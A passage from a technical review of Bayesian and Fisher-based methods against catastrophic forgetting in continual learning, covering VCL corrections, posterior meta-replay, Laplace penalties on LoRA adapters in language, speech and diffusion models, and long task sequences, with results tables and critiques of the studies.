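\hat\ell_i(\theta)=\theta^\top\mathbb E_{q_t}[\nabla\ell_i]+\tfrac12(\theta-m_t)^\top\,\mathbb E_{q_t}[\nabla^2\ell_i]\,(\theta-m_t),$$

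where $m_t$ is the mean of $q_t$. The surrogate resembles a second-order Taylor expansion, except that it averages the gradient and curvature over $q_t$.

When example $t+1$ arrives, the joint objective is the expected sum of all the losses plus $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the prior. Multiplying and dividing by $q_t$ inside the logarithm turns this into

$$\mathbb E_q[\ell_{t+1}]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_t)+\sum_{i=0}^{t}\mathbb E_q\big[\ell_i-\hat\ell_i\big].$$

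The first two terms are VCL's loss. The last term is the correction, and including it recovers the best joint fit within the family. The sum of $\ell_i-\hat\ell_i$ equals the error function $e_t$ up to a constant, so the correction is the same quantity as He and Lin's variational gap. Khan's version breaks the gap down by example, so one can ask which old examples a learner most needs to keep.

For a linear model with squared loss, $\ell_i=\tfrac12(y_i-x_i^\top\theta)^2$, the curvature is $x_ix_i^\top$ everywhere. A full Gaussian stores that curvature and the gradient at $m_t$, so the surrogate differs from the loss only by a constant and the correction vanishes. If the Gaussian's covariance is fixed at the identity, it stores no curvature from the data, and the correction for each example is

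$$\ell_i-\hat\ell_i=\tfrac12\big(x_i^\top\theta-x_i^\top m_t\big)^2+\text{constant}.$$

This penalises changes in the model's prediction for $x_i$. A diagonal Gaussian falls in between, storing the squared terms of the expansion and leaving the products of different weight changes to the correction.

For a neural network with output $f_i(\theta)$ before the final nonlinearity, the correction to the fixed-covariance Gaussian is approximately

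$$\mathcal L\big(\hat y_i^{\text{old}},\hat y_i(\theta)\big)+\big(\hat y_i^{\text{old}}-y_i\big)\big[f_i(\theta)-f_i^{\text{lin}}(\theta)\big],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss with the old prediction in place of the label, and $f_i^{\text{lin}}$ is the linearised output. Three common approaches correspond to different treatments of the correction. Dropping it leaves a weight penalty such as VCL's or EWC's. Keeping only the first term gives output matching, which needs old inputs but no labels. Replay computes $\ell_i$ itself from a stored example, and subtracting $\hat\ell_i$ prevents that example from counting twice. Khan suggests replaying examples with large residuals $\hat y_i^{\text{old}}-y_i$, where the second term can be large, and matching outputs on the rest.

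Khan argues that a more accurate posterior needs a smaller correction and so allows quicker adaptation. The paper supports this with derivations and no new experiments, but it cites earlier work in which choosing stored examples in a similar way improved results, including on the large image dataset ImageNet.

Computing the exact correction requires all the old data, and a learner that has all of it can train jointly instead. Correction is easier in federated learning, where separate clients keep their own data and can repeatedly recompute their surrogates at the current joint model. If this process converges, the correction falls to zero. A continual learner can recompute surrogates only for the examples it has stored.

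### Matching outputs instead of weights

Output matching avoids two of the errors described earlier. It allows weight changes that cancel out, because it measures only their combined effect on the output. In the two-weight example, it reproduces the exact posterior, and therefore the correct predictions of 2.01 and 2.96, by storing the input $(1,1)$, penalising changes in the prediction there with precision 100, and adding a weak penalty of precision 1 on the weights.

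A penalty on changes to the old predictions also stays close to the true loss farther from the old weights than the quadratic penalty does. In the earlier two-class example, the true loss rises by 4.6, the prediction penalty by 4.5, and the quadratic penalty by only 0.42.

The method protects the network's outputs only at the inputs it checks. In a linear model, $k$ stored inputs constrain at most $k$ directions in weight space, so a task that depends on many directions needs many stored inputs. Errors can also accumulate in the targets, much as they do in weight space. If each task's targets come from the network as it stood after the previous task, they include any drift in its outputs.

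Experiments with methods that regularise outputs have given mixed results. These methods clearly beat VCL with a coreset in the comparison by Kessler and colleagues. Zhuo and colleagues trained a whole network with their version, which did poorly on class-incremental Split MNIST until it replayed the stored examples instead of relying on the previous posterior.

### One posterior for each task

*Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* learns a separate approximate posterior for each task, with a prior the experimenter can choose freely, instead of using the old posterior as the next prior. To avoid storing every posterior, it trains a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. Given a short vector $e_s$ that identifies task $s$, the hypernetwork $f$ with weights $\psi$ produces the means and variances of that task's posterior.

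The hypernetwork can forget too, so before each new task the method saves a copy with weights $\psi^*$ and vectors $e_s^*$. The training loss for task $t$ then includes the penalty

$$\beta\sum_{s<t}\big\|f(e_s^*,\psi^*)-f(e_s,\psi)\big\|^2.$$

Penalizing the squared distance between the hypernetwork's old and new outputs for earlier tasks keeps those tasks' posteriors close to where they were, without needing old data. For Gaussians, a KL divergence can replace the squared distance, but the choice made little difference. Each posterior has its own projection error and whatever drift the hypernetwork allows, but no errors carry over from the approximations for other tasks.

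On Split CIFAR-10, VCL and meta-replay used the same family of distributions with very different results:

| Method | Just after each task | After all five, label given | After all five, task inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL, separate heads | 95.8% | 61.1% | 16.0% |
| Meta-replay, mean-field Gaussian | 95.6% | 95.4% | 61.9% |
| Meta-replay, one weight setting per task | 94.6% | 93.8% | 54.8% |

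VCL lost almost 35 points and meta-replay 0.2. A mean-field Gaussian is clearly good enough for each task separately, so the forgetting arises when VCL has to combine the tasks in a single Gaussian. However, the gap between the two methods overstates the effect of posterior error, because meta-replay doesn't need a single set of weights that suits every task, and the version with no distribution over the weights forgot less than a point. The researchers also chose most settings by accuracy without a task label, and they warn that the scores with a label may not reflect how well a method can retain old tasks.

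When no task label is given, meta-replay makes a prediction with each task's posterior and uses the least uncertain one. This gave 71.7% accuracy on Split MNIST. Training five separate posteriors gave 68.4%, so forgetting in the hypernetwork was not what limited accuracy. Storing 100 inputs per task and training each posterior to be uncertain about the other tasks' inputs raised accuracy to 90.8%. Using separate heads and inferring the task also raised EWC's accuracy, from 27.3% to 47.7%, without changing how it approximates the posterior.

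The hypernetwork in the image experiments had fewer trainable parameters than the network it generated, so the method needs less storage than keeping every posterior. But it takes longer to train. On Split MNIST, a run with mean-field Gaussians took 542 seconds, compared with 289 for EWC and 221 for VCL. The penalty also takes more computation with each task, although computing it on one random old task per step worked just as well.

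The same work tested whether a richer family helps when the old posterior does serve as the next prior. Its implicit posteriors use a network to turn random noise into weights, and can represent correlations and several peaks. Three regression tasks, each a polynomial over its own range of inputs, gave these mean squared errors:

| Family | One posterior passed on: after each task | At the end | One posterior per task: after each task | At the end |
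|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Gaussian | 0.098 | 0.239 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Implicit, estimated density ratios | 0.241 | 0.462 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Implicit, estimated gradients | 0.015 | 2.094 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The implicit family in the last row fitted each new polynomial much better than the Gaussian did, but it forgot far more when the method passed the posterior on to the next task. It had the lowest error of all when each task had its own posterior. An implicit posterior is easy to sample from but has no formula for its density, which the next task's penalty requires. The method must estimate the density's gradient from a few samples, and that estimate is probably poor away from them. Kessler and colleagues had a similar problem when they fitted a density to their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples.

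On multi-head Split MNIST with 400 units per layer, the implicit family that uses estimated gradients reached a final accuracy of 99.0%, compared with 96.5% for VCL. But it had learned each task better initially, and it lost slightly more accuracy afterwards, 0.8 points compared with 0.2. With 100 units per layer, it lost 3.3 points and VCL lost 1.8.

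## Tests on large pre-trained models

Most of the experiments so far used small networks, and the experimenter had each task's data when measuring the curvature. Developers of large pre-trained models often don't release the original training data, so anyone who wants to fine-tune such a model and preserve its existing abilities has to estimate the curvature from substitute data. Training every weight also takes a lot of memory, so people often train a small set of added weights instead, and the posterior may then cover only those.

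### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pre-trained $m\times n$ weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a change to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb R^{m\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb R^{r\times n}.$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r=16$, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training usually starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter has no effect at first.

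A Laplace penalty can apply to the product $BA$, using curvature for the full matrix, or to $A$ and $B$ separately, using curvature for their own entries. The second option needs much less storage but can misjudge the old loss. If $G$ is the gradient of the old loss with respect to $W$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A}=B^\top G,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial B}=GA^\top.$$

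At the start $B=0$, so the gradient for $A$ is zero on every example. The Fisher information for $A$ is therefore also zero, and the penalty does not restrict $A$. Suppose the matrix is a single weight, with change $ba$ and old loss $\tfrac12h(ba)^2$. The penalty on the separate factors is $\tfrac12h\,a_0^2b^2$, where $a_0$ is the starting value of $a$. If training doubles $a$, the old loss is four times the penalty. A penalty on the product $ba$ does not have this error.

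### Kronecker factors in language and speech models

Chen and Garner (2024), in *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, put the penalty on the product and compared diagonal with Kronecker-factored curvature. They fine-tuned two OPT language models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. OPT's training data include part of the Pile, a public text collection, which let Chen and Garner estimate the curvature from 20,000 of the original examples. They measured forgetting by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) on another 2,000. The table gives the results after fine-tuning on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

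| Penalty | 350M, after MNLI | 350M, after WikiText-103 | 1.3B, after MNLI | 1.3B, after WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.40 | 15.40 | 11.18 | 11.18 |
| None | 523.7 | 31.74 | 23.55 | 24.32 |
| Uniform | 33.65 | 20.61 | 15.66 | 15.93 |
| Diagonal (EWC) | 18.67 | 16.87 | 11.72 | 13.45 |
| Kronecker-factored | 17.24 | 16.08 | 11.45 | 11.55 |

The diagonal penalty prevents most of the forgetting, and Kronecker factors remove between 44% and 84% of the rest. Performance on the new task is about the same with either method. Chen and Garner write that the difference in forgetting between the two methods is less significant for the larger model. With that model, the difference disappears on two of the smaller classification datasets, but on WikiText-103 it grows from 0.8 to 1.9.

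The contrast was sharper in speech synthesis. Chen and Garner adapted StyleTTS 2, a model that imitates voices, to one speaker with an Indian accent, then tested it on nine speakers with other accents. The scores, computed with a speaker-recognition model, measure how similar the synthetic voices are to the real ones.

| Model | Target speaker | Nine other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.216 | 0.293 |
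| LoRA, no penalty | 0.654 | 0.203 |
| LoRA, diagonal | 0.633 | 0.224 |
| LoRA, diagonal, ten times stronger | 0.575 | 0.270 |
| LoRA, Kronecker-factored | 0.648 | 0.280 |

None of the strengths they tried gave the diagonal penalty a good score on both. Ritter and colleagues had found the same on permuted MNIST, so the harm from ignoring correlations isn't limited to small networks trained from scratch.

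However, Kronecker factors need more data to estimate. When Chen and Garner cut the sample from 20,000 examples to 20, the diagonal penalty worked as well as before. With the Kronecker-factored penalty, the smaller model's perplexity after training on MNLI rose from 17.24 to 21.39, which is worse than with the diagonal penalty.

### LaLoRA

In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) introduce LaLoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to $A$ and $B$ themselves. They define three versions. The first is diagonal, the second uses Kronecker factors to include correlations within $A$ and within $B$, and the third also includes correlations between $A$ and $B$.

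They fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama's training data aren't public, so they used three commonsense benchmarks instead, both to estimate the curvature and to measure forgetting. The table pairs settings of the diagonal version with settings of a uniform penalty that retained about the same accuracy on those benchmarks. All figures are means of three runs.

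| Penalty | Commonsense accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Uniform, weak | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Diagonal, $\lambda=10$ | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Uniform, strong | 65.7% | 19.1% |
| Diagonal, $\lambda=10^5$ | 65.7% | 24.9% |

With mild protection, the curvature makes almost no difference. With strong protection, the uniform penalty lowers performance on the new task by nearly 6 points, while the diagonal penalty causes no measurable drop. This difference is probably real, since the standard deviations on mathematics are 1 to 2 points. The advantage over unpenalised LoRA also held with a harder mathematics dataset and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

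Rough substitute data were enough to reduce forgetting. The default curvature estimate used one batch from each benchmark, and an estimate from WinoGrande alone reduced forgetting on all three. But all three test commonsense or science knowledge in short English passages, so the result is weak evidence about whether the same curvature would protect programming or translation. The Laplace derivation also assumes that the pre-trained weights are at a minimum of the loss on these benchmarks, which is unlikely. Sliwa and colleagues propose that developers publish a Laplace approximation along with a model's weights, which would remove the need for substitute data.

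Kronecker factors gave no improvement over the diagonal. Sliwa and colleagues suggest this is partly because Kronecker factors on the adapters reduce to a single Kronecker product on the full matrix, which is a much simpler structure. But a single Kronecker product worked for Chen and Garner. The calculation also inverts the precision of $A$, which is zero at the starting point.

The amount of data is a more likely reason. At the listed batch size of four, one batch per benchmark gives 12 examples and two give 24, close to the sample size at which Kronecker factors got worse in Chen and Garner's experiments. The search over $\lambda$ also covered only a factor of 7 for the Kronecker version, compared with a factor of a million for the diagonal. And because the penalty leaves $A$ free, a better estimate of the curvature for $B$ can become wrong as soon as $A$ changes. Running both penalties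 on the product of $B$ and $A$, with thousands of examples, would separate these explanations.

The listed experimental settings don't include the third version, but it should match the second at this starting point because its extra terms contain the gradient for $A$.

### Several new tasks in a row

Protecting new tasks from one another raises the same choice between the product and its factors. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a pre-trained image model on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes each. The model received no task labels at test time. After each task, they added the product $BA$ to the main weights, started a new adapter and added that task's Fisher information to a running total. Every version below uses a diagonal Fisher.

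| Fisher information | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| For the full matrix, measured once before training | 83.9% |
| For $A$ and $B$ separately | 86.4% |
| For the full matrix, updated after each task | 87.9% |
| Joint training | 92.8% |

Applying the penalty to the full matrix instead of the factors gained 1.5 points, about twice the larger of the two standard deviations. Measuring the curvature in advance lost nearly all the benefit, even though the estimate used data from all ten tasks. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to noise from the frozen weights. Outdated curvature is a simpler explanation, since the network had not yet learned any of the tasks when they measured it. Measuring in advance had worked much better in LaLoRA, where the aim was to protect abilities the model already had.

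The method used to estimate each Fisher entry mattered less. The exact formula on 500 images gave 88.3% and the empirical Fisher gave 87.9%, but their best values of $\lambda$ differed by a factor of 100. Van de Ven found similar results on small networks.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their method on sequences of text classification datasets with two language models, T5-large and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. It averaged 1.4 points above the best competing adapter method with T5-large and 2.8 points above with Llama, but they didn't compare curvature estimates in those runs.

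### A nearly rank-one Fisher in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. In training, it receives an image with a random amount of added noise and learns to predict the noise. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* argues that the Fisher matrix of such a model is close to rank one. When an image is almost all noise, the correct prediction is nearly a scaled copy of the input, whatever the original image was. If the gradients for different images are then all multiples $c(x)$ of one vector $v$, the Fisher matrix is

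$$F=\mathbb E\big[gg^\top\big]=\mathbb E\big[c(x)^2\big]\,vv^\top,$$

and storing $v$ and one number takes no more memory than a diagonal.

The proof has a gap. It treats the network as a linear map $M$ that should equal $\gamma I$, so the gradient is $(M-\gamma I)\,xx^\top$ up to a constant. It then replaces $xx^\top$ with $\|x\|^2I$, but the two are equal only if $x$ is a single number. Without that step, the gradients for different inputs need not be parallel.

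The full Fisher matrix of a small network trained on MNIST fits in memory. Its largest eigenvalue was up to 45 times the second largest. The rank-one matrix approximated it well at medium and high noise, but the diagonal approximation's relative error was close to 100% at every noise level.

It is less clear whether the stored matrix describes curvature in the Laplace sense. The method uses the average gradient as $v$, but this gradient is zero at an exact minimum. A strong common direction may therefore reflect unfinished training as well as the shape of the old loss.

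The continual learning tests used larger image generators trained from scratch, so the results are evidence about diffusion models but not about pre-training. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. Replay here means the new model also learns to match the previous model's outputs on images the previous model generated.

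| Method | MNIST, 5 tasks | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | ImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 102.6 | 115.4 | 265.9 |
| Diagonal penalty | 62.2 | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Rank-one penalty | 65.2 | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Replay | 10.1 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Replay and diagonal | 14.3 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Replay and rank-one | 7.6 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| All classes together | 2.6 | 23.3 | 11.7 |

Replay alone achieves 84% to 97% of the best method's improvement over plain training. Without replay, the rank-one penalty is clearly better than the diagonal penalty only on ImageNet, and even there its average forgetting is higher, at 41.3 against 34.2 for the diagonal penalty. This is roughly what we should expect, since a rank-one penalty constrains the weights in only one direction per task. Replay can protect the other directions, and the penalty then adds a useful constraint.

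A weakness of the comparison with the diagonal penalty is that both penalties used the same strength, 15,000, on every dataset, instead of one tuned for each. The diagonal penalty made replay worse on all three benchmarks in the table, but this could be because it was too strong.

Keeping more directions didn't help either. On CIFAR-10, matrices of rank two to five gave a worse FID (55.6 to 60.4) than rank one (50.5). However, the higher-rank matrices came from a different algorithm that may not have converged, so the additional directions may still matter.

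### Other uses of the Fisher information

*A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa et al., 2026) reports that EWC did worse than no protection on one measure. The model was trained to reconstruct brain scans from healthy volunteers, then from four other groups, ending with brain tumour patients. Peak forgetting, in decibels of reconstruction accuracy, was 10.2 for EWC, 5.9 for plain sequential training and 0.03 for a method that freezes the parts of the network most important to earlier groups.

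EWC scored 0.835 on structural similarity, which was also the training loss, compared with 0.829 for plain training and 0.810 for the freezing method. If the Fisher information came from that loss, EWC may have preserved structural similarity while the brightness of individual points drifted. The study can't confirm this because it compares whole methods and doesn't vary the curvature. The same could happen with any substitute loss, because even an exact posterior protects only what its likelihood measures.

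*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Fisher information to choose training data instead of penalising weight changes. Its scores divide gradients by the square root of the Fisher entries, so entries near zero can inflate the scores by a factor of 31,000. Raising the lowest half of the entries to a common floor increased the reported gain from 3.0 to 5.5. Making all entries equal reduced the gain to 3.4, though this also changed the overall scale of the scores. The differences between entries seem to be informative, but the smallest estimates are unreliable, and EWC uses the same estimates to determine which weights can move freely.

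### Long sequences

Chen and Garner estimated the curvature and then fine-tuned a model once, as did Sliwa and colleagues. Because each study used only one approximate posterior, the results can't show how errors build up over many updates. Zheng and colleagues ran image experiments with up to 20 tasks. On CIFAR-100, their method's final accuracy fell from 90.0% with 5 tasks to 85.5% with 20, while LoRA without a penalty fell from 87.2% to 74.8%. They say a main limitation is that the Fisher estimate becomes less accurate over longer sequences, and suggest re-estimating it with stored examples.

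Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, taught a language model 100 sets of questions and answers in a row. With plain fine-tuning, the model retained 1.2% of the answers on average over three datasets. The best single method on each dataset averaged 8.1%, and a combination of four methods reached 34.9%. The model learned each new set almost perfectly, so forgetting explains nearly all of the missing answers.

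They tested every combination of four methods, which makes it possible to estimate what each one adds on average:

| Method added | Arbitrary symbols | Fictional facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty (synaptic intelligence) | +0.3 | +5.8 | +6.3 |
| Matching old outputs on new data | +5.7 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Replay of generated examples | +9.5 | +18.5 | +19.3 |
| Merging each adapter into the weights | +5.9 | +14.9 | +20.5 |

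The weight penalty helped on two datasets, but much less than replay did. An earlier search stage also included online EWC, and no method used alone advanced to that stage's 50-task round.

The penalty may be weak partly because Zhang and colleagues attach importance values to the entries of $A$ and $B$, then merge the adapter and start a new one, which leaves the old values on new entries with different roles. On the arbitrary symbols, the penalty and merging worked significantly less well together than their separate effects would predict. The full-matrix Fisher of Zheng and colleagues avoids this mismatch because the entries of $W$ keep their roles after a merge.

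Both penalties in that search are diagonal. Kronecker factors helped most in the 50-task experiment of Ritter and colleagues, which used a small network. A large model has far more freedom to fit new tasks, so a diagonal penalty's unnecessary restrictions might matter less, but a rank-16 adapter removes much of that freedom. None of these studies of large models tested Kronecker-factored curvature on a long task sequence or fitted a variational posterior to an adapter.
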